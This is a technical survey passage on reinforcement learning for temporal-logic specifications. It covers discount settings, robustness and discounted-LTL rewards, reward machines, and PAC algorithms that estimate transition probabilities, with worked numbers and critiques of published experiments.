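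A designer can also use the automaton to guide the robot towards unexplored stages of the task. Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest potential-based reward shaping as future work. The designer gives each product state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ that is higher when more of the task is complete, and adds

$$\Gamma_B(s)\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$. In the return of a whole run, almost all of these terms cancel. What remains is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for all policies, and a last term that vanishes if the discounts along the run multiply to 0.

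This last condition fails in a rejecting loop with $\gamma=1$. Suppose a robot must visit a red zone and then settle in a yellow one, and $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 0.5 at the red zone. With $\gamma=1$, a robot that visits the red zone but then circles outside the yellow one forever keeps the bonus of 0.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, each further step subtracts 0.005, and the discounted sum of these penalties exactly cancels the bonus. Shaping is therefore another reason to keep $\gamma$ below 1.

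If a simulator can place the robot anywhere, training runs can also start in random states, so that some begin close to a reward. Bozkurt and colleagues did this in the first of their two experiments.

### Experiments with tables of values

The published experiments with exact tables use small systems. The table lists those with a stated number of training runs, or episodes.

| Task | States | Episodes | Other methods tested | Result |
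|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two chains (Hahn and colleagues) | 41 | 20,000 of 80 steps | None | Probability 0.5 for low $\zeta$, 1 for high $\zeta$ |
| Settle in a safe cell (Bozkurt and colleagues) | 80, with the automaton | 100,000 of 100 steps | None | Probability 1 from the corner cell |
| Check on a baby and recharge (Bozkurt and colleagues) | 940, with the automaton | 100,000 of 1,000 steps | None | A policy, but no overall probability |
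| Pass a random gate (Shao and Kwiatkowska) | 40 | 40,000 of 100 steps | Three | Fastest with both of their additions; 0.8 is the best possible |
| Return to either of two camps on ice (Shao and Kwiatkowska) | 64 | 6,000 of 200 steps | Three | Best policy after about 150,000 steps |

The two chains belong to a set of 21 models with 3 to 122 states, on which Hahn and colleagues tested the reward that ends the run at random. The learner found the highest possible satisfaction probability on all of them, and a model checker with full access to each MDP confirmed it. The set includes the two-by-two grid on which the Rabin rewards fail. But in 19 of the 21 models, the best probability is 1, and in the other two it is 0.5 and 0.823, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks in which every policy sometimes fails.

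On the two chains, every $\zeta$ is correct in theory. But for low $\zeta$, Q-learning gave both chains the same value, so Mungojerrie chose between them at random, which gives a satisfaction probability of 0.5. As $\zeta$ rose, the satisfaction probability jumped to 1. The estimated value of the chain that ends in a rejecting component reached its true satisfaction probability of 0 only at $\zeta=0.9999$.

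Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$ on a grid where the robot slips sideways with probability 0.2. In the first task, the shortest route from the corner to a safe cell enters an unsafe cell with probability 0.2, but the learner found a longer route that avoids this risk completely. The estimated probabilities were least accurate in two cells where the return is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Bozkurt and colleagues attribute this to the variance of the return. They gradually lowered the step size to 0.001, which reduces such errors.

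In the second task, the robot must alternate between visiting a baby and returning to its charger, avoid a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby wakes up. The formula needs an automaton with 47 states, although the grid has only 20 cells. Under the learned policy, the robot heads for the charger while the baby sleeps and for the adult if the baby wakes.

Only Shao and Kwiatkowska compared several methods, testing their own against the rewards of Hahn, Bozkurt, Hasanbeig and their colleagues. They repeated every experiment 100 times and used PRISM to compute the exact satisfaction probability of the current policy every 10,000 steps.

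In the gate task, a tempting row of nine accepting cells leads to a dead end. The right route takes ten moves and passes a gate that lets the robot through with probability 0.8. The method with growing rewards and counterfactual updates learned fastest. Learning took longer with the rewards of Bozkurt, Hahn and their colleagues, and did not converge with the reward of Hasanbeig and colleagues.

The size of the rewards explains much of this. Shao and Kwiatkowska ran the method of Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.99$. At these settings, the dead-end row is worth about 0.61 and the right route about 0.72, so the learner has to detect a small difference. With growing rewards, the row is worth about 0.31. The comparison is a fair test of the counter, because the two methods otherwise use the same reward. It does not show how the older method performs with the much higher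 discount factors that Bozkurt and colleagues chose.

In the ice environment, the two versions with counterfactual updates converged after about 150,000 steps, while the three competing methods had barely started to improve after 1.2 million. The formula allows the robot to keep returning forever to either of two camps, and counterfactual updates let it learn about both choices from the same step.

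In a third task, a robot in an office must either patrol a corridor or write a letter and then alternate between getting tea and working. This task also shows what the extra updates cost in time:

| Method | Time for 6 million steps | Time to reach the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Growing rewards | 170.9 s | 96.8 s |
| Counterfactual updates | 206.3 s | 70.2 s |
| Both | 236.1 s | 27.5 s |

Adding counterfactual updates to growing rewards made each step about 38% slower, but the learner needed about 0.7 million steps instead of 3.4 million.

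Shao and Kwiatkowska also varied the settings on the gate task. Learning failed with $\gamma=0.9$, which multiplies the value of the right route by about 0.35, and also with a largest reward of 0.5. More cautious settings than the defaults, with $\gamma=0.995$ or a largest reward of 0.01, did no harm. For a task of this size, erring towards high discount factors and small rewards is therefore better.

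### Neural networks and continuous states

A table has one entry per state and action, so it cannot represent a robot arm with continuous joint angles. A neural network usually replaces the table and estimates the value from the state. Most guarantees for tables then no longer apply.

One reason is that each update changes the network's estimates for many states at once. If a rejecting region looks similar to states near the goal, training on the goal can raise the rejecting region's values too, so starting them at 0 no longer ensures that they stay there. A discount below 1 still makes the exact Bellman update a contraction, but the network can only approximate that update, and the error can grow from one update to the next. Q-learning with a network can therefore diverge even where the table version converges.

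Continuous choices also remove the thresholds for $\gamma$ and $\zeta$. The proofs that these thresholds exist assume a finite number of policies. Suppose a robot can drive at any speed $x$ between 0 and 1, needs $1/x$ steps, and arrives safely with probability $0.9-(x-0.2)^2$. The best speed is 0.2. For every $\gamma<1$, a slightly higher speed maximises the discounted reward, so no discount factor below 1 gives exactly the best policy. The loss can be small, though. At $\gamma=0.99$ the reward-maximising speed is about 0.26, and the robot arrives safely with probability 0.896.

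Shao and Kwiatkowska leave continuous systems to future work and suggest dividing the state space into finitely many regions. They mention that Cai and colleagues (2021) extended the accepting frontier to continuous control. Xuan and colleagues list that paper among the works that allow $\gamma=1$. With this setting, even an exact table can keep false values.

The evidence for trained networks is therefore a measured success rate on particular tasks, such as the 79% that Abate and colleagues report for their robot among coloured zones. Such a rate can help a designer, but it does not show how close the policy is to the best one.

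### Signs that training is failing

Some symptoms point to a likely cause:

- The average return rises, but the measured satisfaction probability stays flat. The learner is probably collecting rewards from accepting visits that later stop. Raising $\gamma_B$ or $\zeta$ reduces this false credit.
- An estimate is above 1. The return of the two-discount reward never exceeds 1, so the excess comes from the starting values, the network or a programming error.
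- Estimates stay at their starting values. Either no run has found a reward yet, or $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that false values hardly fade.
- The robot circles in a safe region where all actions have nearly the same value. Lowering $\gamma$ slightly makes delay more costly.
- The policy changes whenever $\gamma$ goes up. The earlier setting was probably below the threshold, and the new one may be too.
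- Most runs end in the automaton's trap within a few steps. Random ε-actions may be guessing too early.
- The value of a successful loop depends on the length of the training runs. The program may be treating the time limit as a failure. With $\gamma_B=0.99$, a state that accepts at every step is then worth only 0.63 in runs of 100 steps, instead of 1. The last update should use the estimated value of the next state, like any other update.

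## Rewards computed from the formula without an automaton

The surrogate rewards discussed so far keep the standard meaning of LTL and need an automaton to determine when the agent is rewarded. A designer who is willing to change that meaning, or to evaluate only runs of bounded length, can compute the reward directly from the formula.

### Robustness scores

Signal temporal logic (STL) replaces true-or-false propositions with comparisons of measured quantities, such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle is above 2 metres", and attaches a time interval to each temporal operator. A run then has a robustness score, which measures by how much it satisfies or violates the formula. If $x_t$ is the measured quantity at step $t$ and the interval runs from 0 to $T$, the scores are

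$$\rho(\mathsf{G}\,x>c)=\min_{0\le t\le T}(x_t-c),\qquad\qquad \rho(\mathsf{F}\,x>c)=\max_{0\le t\le T}(x_t-c).$$

For distances of 3, 1 and 4 metres and $c=2$, "always" scores −1 because the smallest distance is 1 metre below $c$, and "eventually" scores +2 because the largest is 2 metres above it. A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign.

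*Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Aksaray and colleagues, 2015) compares maximising the expected score with maximising the satisfaction probability. The score gives graded feedback, so a learner can improve on a near miss before its first success. When no policy can satisfy the formula, every policy has satisfaction probability 0, but the expected score is still highest for those that come closest.

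### When a higher average score means more failures

The two objectives can disagree. Suppose one policy scores +10 or −1 with equal chance, and another scores +1 with probability 0.95 and −1 otherwise. Their expected scores are

$$0.5\cdot10-0.5\cdot1=4.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\cdot1-0.05\cdot1=0.9.$$

A learner that maximises expected robustness chooses the first policy, which satisfies the formula half the time, over the second, which satisfies it 95% of the time. If the formula must hold with probability at least 0.8, only the second policy meets the requirement.

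Capping the scores reduces the problem. If scores are capped at $m\ge1$, the first policy's expected score is $(m-1)/2$ for $m\le10$, so the second policy has the higher expected score for any cap below 2.8. A cap also gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. Runs that violate the formula score at most 0 and the others at most $m$, so this probability is at least the expected score divided by $m$. To guarantee a probability of 0.8 this way, the expected score must be at least $0.8m$, which many good policies will not reach.

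Jones and colleagues prove that, for certain systems, maximising expected robustness also maximises the satisfaction probability. They report that maximising expected robustness did better on both measures in simulated robot navigation when training was short. This is plausible, since graded feedback matters most when successes are rare, but the two objectives can still conflict on other systems.

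### Truncated LTL

A maximum over a run is not a sum of rewards, which is what Q-learning maximises. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, mention an earlier method that uses the approximation

$$\max_t r_t\ \approx\ \frac1\beta\ln\sum_t e^{\beta r_t}.$$

A learner can then receive $e^{\beta r_t}$ at each step. But with $\beta=1$, a score of 10 counts about 8,000 times as much as a score of 1, which makes the risky policy in the example look even better.

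Li and colleagues avoid the sum by giving the whole score as a single reward at the end of the episode, so the feedback is graded but infrequent. Their logic, truncated LTL, applies to finite runs of any length and does not require time bounds. They argue that a designer who wants a robot to put a beer in the fridge should not have to guess how long opening the door will take. Their learning algorithm samples complete runs, gives a run with score $R$ a weight proportional to $e^{R/\eta}$, where $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favor high-scoring runs, and moves the policy's parameters to the weighted average. It needs no value for individual steps.

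Cutting off the run changes what some formulas mean. One of their test tasks requires a simulated arm to "eventually always" stay within 0.2 of a goal. The worst margin is computed from each step to the end of the run, and the score is the largest of these values. Starting later leaves fewer steps that could lower the worst margin, so the score always equals the margin at the last step. An arm that swings around and touches the goal at the end scores as well on this part as one that arrived early and stayed.

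In a harder task, the arm had to visit three goals in order while avoiding obstacles. The robustness reward led to much better policies than a tuned reward based on distances, and a reward given only for discrete events failed. Li and colleagues also used robustness to measure success, which favours the method trained on it. Their test on a real Baxter robot gives more direct evidence. The robot learned to put bread into a toaster from 80 rounds of ten six-second attempts. The final policy succeeded in all ten test trials, while a policy trained with a hand-written reward never learned when to open the gripper.

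They had to rescale the gripper's readings, which run from 0 to 100, to match the other measurements. Without rescaling, a small change in one quantity could outweigh a large change in another. Choosing the units is therefore part of designing the reward, even though the formula generates the rest. (The printed score for avoiding both table and toaster takes the larger of the two margins. It should take the smaller, because otherwise the arm could hit the toaster without penalty while it is far from the table.)

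### Operators that expire or fade

Robustness measures margins in space. Geometric LTL and discounted LTL instead make events count less the later they happen.

In geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, temporal operators expire at random. If "eventually goal" expires with probability $1-\lambda$ at each step, a robot that first reaches the goal at step $n$ does so before the operator expires with probability $\lambda^n$. Hahn and colleagues also end runs at random, but only at accepting transitions, so their method does not penalize slow progress. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur and colleagues object that geometric LTL has no clear meaning for nested operators.

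Discounted LTL gives every run a value between 0 and 1 without any random expiry. A proposition is worth 1 or 0, "not" turns a value $v$ into $1-v$, "or" takes the larger value, and $\mathsf{X}_\lambda$ multiplies the value at the next step by $\lambda<1$. If $n$ is the first step at which $p$ becomes true, or for "always" the first at which it becomes false, then

$$\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,p=\lambda^n,\qquad\qquad \mathsf{G}_\lambda\,p=1-\lambda^n.$$

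If this never happens, the values are 0 and 1. A policy's value is the average over its runs. In the short/long example, the two actions have the same values as with an ordinary discounted reward, so "short" still has the higher value for $\lambda$ below 0.956. But "short" is now the right answer, because the formula itself penalizes delay.

With discounting, the original probability threshold loses its meaning. At $\lambda=0.99$, a value of about 0.8 for $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\mathit{goal}$ can come from a policy that always arrives at step 22 or from one that arrives immediately with probability 0.8. The value never exceeds the probability of reaching the goal, so a high value is still good evidence for reachability. For safety, the value is never below the probability of staying safe. Staying forever in dock B, from the earlier example, has a discounted value of about 0.99 even though the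 robot is almost sure to slip out eventually.

A robot can score well even on a contradiction such as $\mathsf{G}\,p\wedge\mathsf{F}\,\neg p$, which no run satisfies. Under discounting with $\lambda=0.99$, a robot that keeps $p$ true for 69 steps and then makes it false gets a value of about 0.5, because each conjunct is then about half satisfied.

### What can be computed and learned

In return, discounting makes a PAC guarantee possible. The table lists the results Alur and colleagues prove or collect. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that reads the labels of a run and outputs a reward on each transition. "Uniformly discounted" means all operators in the formula share one discount factor.

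| Requirement | Memory for an optimal policy | Computing an optimal policy when the MDP is known | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted rewards | Finite | Possible | Possible |
| LTL | Finite | Possible | Impossible |
| Discounted LTL | Can be infinite | Open | Possible |
| Uniformly discounted LTL | Finite | Possible | Possible |

Discounted LTL can be learned even though nobody knows how to compute its optimal policies in general, because a learner only has to get close to the best value. Two runs that agree for long enough have almost the same value, so the learner can ignore everything after step

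$$T\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest discount factor in the formula. For $\lambda_{\max}=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 459 steps. The proof adds the whole history of labels to the state and applies a known PAC algorithm for a fixed horizon. With a single proposition there can be $2^{459}$ histories, or about $10^{138}$, so the guarantee says little about practical training. The definition of PAC learning used here also requires only that some bound on the number of mistakes exists, not a polynomial one as in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

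Optimal policies can need infinite memory because different discount factors make values shrink at different rates. In one example, a robot leaves its starting state after a random number of steps $k$. It then chooses how long to stay in a second state before moving to a third. The formula is $\mathsf{F}_{\lambda_1}\mathsf{G}_{\lambda_2}p_1\wedge\mathsf{F}_{\lambda_2}p_2$, with $p_1$ true in the second state and $p_2$ in the third. With $\lambda_1=0.9$ and $\lambda_2=0.99$, the best stay is about 74 steps if $k=1$, 127 if $k=10$ and 203 if $k=20$. The policy must therefore remember $k$, which has no upper limit, so finite memory is not enough.

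### Why memory returns to the state

Most of these methods still store some information about the run, because a formula's value depends on the past even when its semantics are changed.

Jones and colleagues store the last $\tau$ regions the robot visited, where $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to check the inner part of the formula. Suppose a robot moves among 25 regions and at each step stays where it is or enters one of at most four neighbours. The number of possible histories is then at most $25\cdot5^3=3{,}125$ for $\tau=4$ and about $5\times10^{21}$ for $\tau=30$.

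For uniformly discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues build a reward machine from the formula, working up from its smallest parts:

- For a proposition, the machine pays $1-\lambda$ at every step if the proposition is true at the start, and otherwise nothing. The discounted sum is then 1 or 0.
- For "not", it replaces each reward $c$ by $(1-\lambda)-c$.
- For "next", it waits one step before starting the machine for the inner formula.
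- For "or", it runs two machines together and keeps track of the difference between their totals. Once the one behind can no longer catch up, the other continues alone.
- For "eventually", it starts a new copy of the inner machine at each step and drops those that can no longer have the highest total.

The learner then works in the product of this machine and the MDP, as it would with an LTL automaton. For $\mathsf{F}_\lambda\,\mathit{goal}$, the machine only needs to record whether the robot has reached the goal.

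### Reward monitors that pay at every step

A monitor can also keep running scores in registers. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, give each proposition a value between 0 and 1, such as how upright a pole is. The register for "always" stores the lowest value so far, and the register for "eventually" stores the highest. The reward after each step is the current value of the whole formula. If a run breaks a safety rule, a fixed penalty replaces all later rewards.

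This feedback comes at every step, unlike that of truncated LTL, but summing the intermediate scores again changes the objective. In a 100-step episode, a robot that scores 0.6 at every step collects 60, while one that scores 0 for the first 50 steps and 1 for the rest collects 50.

Their product MDP, as defined, pairs the system's state with the monitor's state but leaves out the registers. The monitor's state changes the same way whatever the labels are, so it does not record whether the robot has already visited a red zone. Their theorem that a policy needs only the product state therefore seems to require adding the registers, which makes the state space much larger.

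Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in 12 simulated environments. The table shows average task completion during training for five of them.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | True-or-false monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
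| Frozen Lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the true-or-false one in 11 environments but lost in Frozen Lake, which contradicts the paper's claim that the graded monitor always does at least as well. It clearly beat the hand-written reward only in Mountain Car and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Task completion is itself a graded score, so these figures are not satisfaction probabilities. In a pole-balancing task, for example, it averages the same two quantities that the graded monitor rewards.

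### Reward machines for deadlines

Deadlines are harder to monitor because several can be running at once. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) start a new clock for each deadline. Suppose a robot must eventually reach a region and from then on return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Each observation outside the region creates a copy of a timed automaton with its clock at 0, and every copy must accept. The learner's state includes a list of the clocks and weights for how much of the reward depends on each automaton state.

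The rewards follow the two-discount scheme that Bozkurt and colleagues introduced in 2019. The robustness margins serve only to blur the boundaries of regions. For example, a position just inside a region counts as inside with probability 0.6, which encourages the robot to stay away from the edge. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai do not maximise expected robustness, because this may favour policies that do very well on a few runs and often fail on the rest.

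They prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. But this requires the full reward at every step, which is impossible if the robot first has to travel to a target. Lower returns are hard to interpret because the copies share the reward. Suppose the robot leaves the region three times for one observation and always comes back in time. Seven eighths of the weight is then permanently in an accepting state. If the robot leaves a fourth time and never comes back, it violates the formula but keeps receiving that share of the reward.

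The experiments used five simulated control tasks, including a cart with a pole and a robotic hand. The controlled position had to go above 3 and later below −3, always stay between −6 and 6, and return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target. Without the deadline, the reward machine quickly led to a satisfaction rate of 1 in most tasks. With the deadline, the learned policies were still optimal or nearly so, while those trained on robustness scores with stored histories or a recurrent network did much worse. These alternatives differed from the reward machine in both memory and reward, so the comparison does not show which mattered more. Removing the blurred boundaries hardly changed the satisfaction rate but usually lowered the robustness. The program set both discount factors to 0.99, although the theory requires different values.

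A designer can also write the reward machine by hand and use STL only to detect events. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, prefer formulas with short horizons, because a long formula's score is not very informative in the middle of an episode. In one task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to region A and then to region B. It earned a reward of 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A, and 10 in B. Some training runs produced policies that stayed near A and collected about 800 in total. They then added an STL formula that ends the episode if the cart stays on A's side for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. With this formula, all ten training runs reached about 3,000. The designer still had to anticipate the poor policy and choose the rewards.

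## Estimating the transition probabilities first

A learner can estimate the transition probabilities from samples and apply the methods for known MDPs to the estimates, instead of learning from a reward. Because the estimates have errors, this gives an interval for the satisfaction probability rather than a single number. The learner also needs some prior knowledge about the system, since samples alone cannot rule out a rare transition that would make an infinite run violate the requirement. The algorithms differ mainly in the prior knowledge they require.

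### From samples to an interval

For an LTL formula, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run the system and count how often each action in each state led to each successor.
2. Turn the counts into frequencies, each with a margin of error.
3. Form the product of the estimated MDP and an automaton for the formula.
4. Find the accepting end components of the product, in which a policy can stay forever and satisfy the acceptance condition.
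5. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the highest probability of reaching one of them.

If the bounds are too far apart, the learner collects more samples and repeats the steps.

One observed step improves the estimates for every automaton state, so the product needs no separate samples. The estimates also remain useful if the designer changes the formula.

The automaton can be a deterministic Rabin automaton, even though its pairs $(F_i,I_i)$ are a poor basis for rewards. For each pair, the program deletes the states in $F_i$, finds the maximal end components of what is left, and keeps those that contain a state from $I_i$. This step uses only the graph of the MDP.

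### Bounded value iteration

Ordinary value iteration approaches the highest reachability probability from below but does not show how far away it still is. Bounded value iteration adds an upper bound. The version that Palasamudram and colleagues take from Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger's *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) also allows for sampling error. It replaces each observed frequency by a cautious estimate $\hat P(s,a,s')$, which is the frequency minus Hoeffding's margin, or 0 if that is negative. The cautious estimates for one action add up to less than 1. The lower bound treats the missing probability as if it led to certain failure, and the upper bound as if it led to the goal:

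$$L(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,L(s'),$$

$$U(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\,U(s')+\Big(1-\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\Big).$$

The bounds of a state are the largest $L(s,a)$ and the largest $U(s,a)$ over its actions. At the start, $L$ is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, while $U$ is 1 everywhere.

Suppose "short" has reached the goal in 600 of 1,000 attempts and the trap in the other 400. With a 5% chance of error per estimate, the margin is about 0.043, so the cautious estimates are 0.557 for the goal and 0.357 for the trap, which leaves a probability of 0.086 unassigned. The lower bound on reaching the goal is 0.557. The upper bound should be $0.557+0.086=0.643$, but the equations give 1 because the trap leads only to itself, so its upper bound stays at its starting value of 1.

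The same thing happens in any end component outside the goal, even if the probabilities are exact. This is why the bounds stalled at 0.5 and 1 in the earlier example by Palasamudram and colleagues.

The program merges the component into one state and gives every action that stays inside it the value 0, because a run that stays there never reaches the goal. If the component contains a goal state, the value is 1 instead. In that example the merged state has no other actions, so both its bounds are 0, and both bounds at the initial state become 0.5. For rooms A and B, the upper bound falls to 0.5. Under the finished policy, the agent has to walk to the room with the best exit and leave through it.

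Merging is only safe if the component has no undiscovered exits. If every possible transition has probability at least $p_{\min}$, the chance of missing an exit in $n$ samples of an action is at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. To keep it below $\delta_C$, the learner needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta_C}{\ln(1-p_{\min})}$$

samples. For $\delta_C=0.05$ that is 299 samples at $p_{\min}=0.01$ and 29,956 at $p_{\min}=0.0001$. Guessing $p_{\min}$ too high is dangerous. In dock B, where the robot slips out with probability 0.0001 per step, a learner that assumed 0.01 would stop looking after 299 trials, and with probability 0.97 it would have seen no slip and would take the dock for safe.

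### When the graph is known

Fu and Topcu (2014) gave an early PAC algorithm of this kind in *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints*. A state counts as "known" once the learner has sampled all of its actions often enough. The learner merges all unknown states into a single accepting state, so the policy that looks best tends to head for unexplored states. They prove that for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, this policy either performs within $\alpha$ of the best policy over $T$ steps or reaches an unknown state with probability at least $\alpha$. The learner recomputes the policy only when a state becomes known, so at most once per state of the system.

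The accuracy that the estimates need depends on the number of states $N$ and the horizon $T$. If every estimated probability is within

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{NT}$$

of the true one, then for any policy, the probability of reaching an accepting end component within $T$ steps differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two MDPs. To prove it, they replace true probabilities by estimates one time step at a time. A step has at most $N$ successors, each with an error of at most $\varepsilon/(NT)$, so each replacement changes the result by at most $\varepsilon/T$, and there are $T$ replacements.

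$N$ is the number of states in the system, not in the product, because the automaton's next state follows from the system's next state. A large automaton therefore does not make the accuracy requirement stricter, though it slows the computation and may increase $T$. $T$ is the number of steps after which, from every state, the best policy's probability of having reached an accepting end component is within $\varepsilon$ of its final value. In the short/long example, $T$ is at most 10. In general, it depends on the unknown MDP, so the user has to supply an upper bound or try increasing values.

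With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's chance of succeeding within $T$ steps is within $3\varepsilon$ of the best possible satisfaction probability. The horizon accounts for one $\varepsilon$ of this bound and the estimation errors for the other two. The number of samples is polynomial in $N$, $|A|$, $T$, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Fu and Topcu do not list the graph as an input, but their definition of an accurate model requires the model to have exactly the same possible transitions as the true MDP. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, therefore count the graph as information that Fu and Topcu's algorithm needs.

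### How loose the bound is

A polynomial bound can still be enormous. Fu and Topcu's larger test is a 10×10 grid with $T=50$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the estimates on such a grid must be accurate to $0.1/(100\cdot 50)=0.00002$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with $\delta=0.05$ for each transition, this takes

$$\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\cdot 0.00002^2}\ \approx\ 4.6\text{ billion}$$

samples of every state-action pair. The resulting policy is only guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the best one. For comparison, 185 runs of 50 steps are enough to estimate one fixed policy's success rate over 50 steps to within 0.1.

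Much of this comes from the factor $N$. The proof allows an action to lead to any of the 100 cells, but in this grid it leads to at most three, the intended cell and its two neighbours. If the graph is known, the other cells contribute no error, so 3 can replace $N$. The required accuracy is then about 0.00067, and 4.2 million samples per pair are enough. This is still pessimistic, because it assumes all the errors shift the result in the same direction at every step.

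The published experiments used far fewer samples. On an eight-state MDP with $T=15$, all states became known after 274,968 steps for a target error of 0.01, 136,403 steps for 0.02 and 55,321 steps for 0.05. The first two runs gave the optimal policy. The third gave a policy that succeeds from the initial state with probability 0.22 instead of 0.22445. On the grid, which had four kinds of ground, the robot had to keep visiting three regions while avoiding obstacles. It found the optimal policy after 155,089 steps, and the policy changed only four times, once for each kind of ground.

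These runs do not test the theorem. Under the paper's definition, a transition is known when the variance of its estimate, times a constant, is below the required accuracy. But a confidence interval depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and much larger here. This is why halving the target error doubled the number of steps instead of quadrupling it. On the eight-state MDP with a target error of 0.01, a transition of probability 0.5 passes the published test after about 17,600 samples. Its standard error is then about 0.004, while the theorem requires an accuracy of about 0.00003. The policies were good because choosing the right actions took much less precision than the proof requires.

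### When the smallest probability is known

A learner that knows a lower bound on $p_{\min}$ does not need to know the graph, because it can work out when it has sampled enough to treat an unseen transition as absent. According to Perez and colleagues, *Verification of Markov Decision Processes Using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil and colleagues, 2014) uses such a bound to give a PAC guarantee for reachability with no time limit, and extends the result to LTL. Perez and colleagues describe the algorithm of Ashok and colleagues as an "anytime" method for reachability, meaning that it gives a result whenever the user stops it, and say it should extend to LTL in the same way.

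Palasamudram and colleagues adapt the argument of Ashok and colleagues and derive an explicit sample bound. Let $r$ be a horizon long enough that later steps hardly matter, $p$ a lower bound on $p_{\min}$, and $\delta_P$ the permitted error for each transition. Then it is enough to sample each relevant pair

$$\frac{32\,r^2\ln(2/\delta_P)}{\varepsilon^2\,p^{2r}}$$

times. In the short/long example, with $r=10$, $p=\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta_P=0.05$, this is about $10^{26}$ samples.

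The exponent $2r$ is an artifact of the proof. At each step, the proof multiplies the largest successor error by $1/p$, the largest possible number of successors, so the factors of $1/p$ accumulate. But the error carried over from the successors is an average weighted by the true probabilities, which sum to 1, so it does not grow. Only the new error at each step needs the factor $1/p$. Applying the factor only there replaces $p^{2r}$ with $p^2$, and the example then needs about 120 million samples per pair.

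*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin and colleagues, 2022) gives a PAC algorithm for LTL that assumes a generative model, a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Wang and colleagues' experiments relied on the same kind of access, which real systems rarely offer. The PAC algorithm also needs a known lower bound on $p_{\min}$, according to *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2025).

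Majumdar and colleagues reuse a rule by Voloshin and colleagues for ruling out a transition. For 100 states, four actions, $p_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, it requires about 193,000 samples of an action. A simpler argument bounds the probability of never observing a transition that exists. With the permitted error divided among all 40,000 potential transitions, it requires about 1,400 samples. The rule needs more samples because it requires an estimate accurate to $p_{\min}$, although observing a transition once proves that it exists.

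### When the time to settle is known

Perez and colleagues instead use the ε-recurrence time. For a Markov chain, this is the smallest $T$ such that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, a run of $T$ steps visits every state of some BSCC twice. By then, the run has reached the states it will keep visiting forever. For an MDP, $T$ is the largest such time over all memoryless deterministic policies. In the short/long example it is 11 steps, ten to reach the goal or the trap and one more to visit it again. For a robot in dock B, it is about 30,000 steps at $\varepsilon=0.05$, because the run does not enter a BSCC until the robot slips out.

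Their algorithm, ω-PAC, does not need the graph or a generative model. It treats every pair with fewer than $k$ samples as a transition to an accepting state, computes the best policy, runs it for $T$ steps from the initial state, and updates the estimates. It stops when every action in every state that the policy can reach within $T$ steps has $k$ samples. With

$$k=\left\lceil\frac{|S|^2T^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|S||A|}{\delta}\right\rceil,$$

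the final policy is within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to one successor and claims the result for all of them. Another factor of $|S|$ inside the logarithm closes the gap.) The number of steps during which the current policy is worse than $9\varepsilon$ from the best is, up to logarithmic factors, at most proportional to

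$$\frac{|S|^3\,|A|\,T^3}{\varepsilon^4},$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. Here $S$ is the state space of the product, so a larger automaton raises the bound.

In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells without falling into a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, and $T$ was 19. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.1$, the formula requires about 71 million samples per pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best. The program finished in about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. They then varied $k$ on a chain of eight states, with 20 runs for each value. A small $k$ was usually enough, and they conclude that it should be possible to tighten the bounds.

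A user who knows $p_{\min}$ but not $T$ can use the bound

$$T\ \le\ 2|S|\,\frac{\ln(\varepsilon/2)}{\ln\big(1-p_{\min}^{|S|}\big)}.$$

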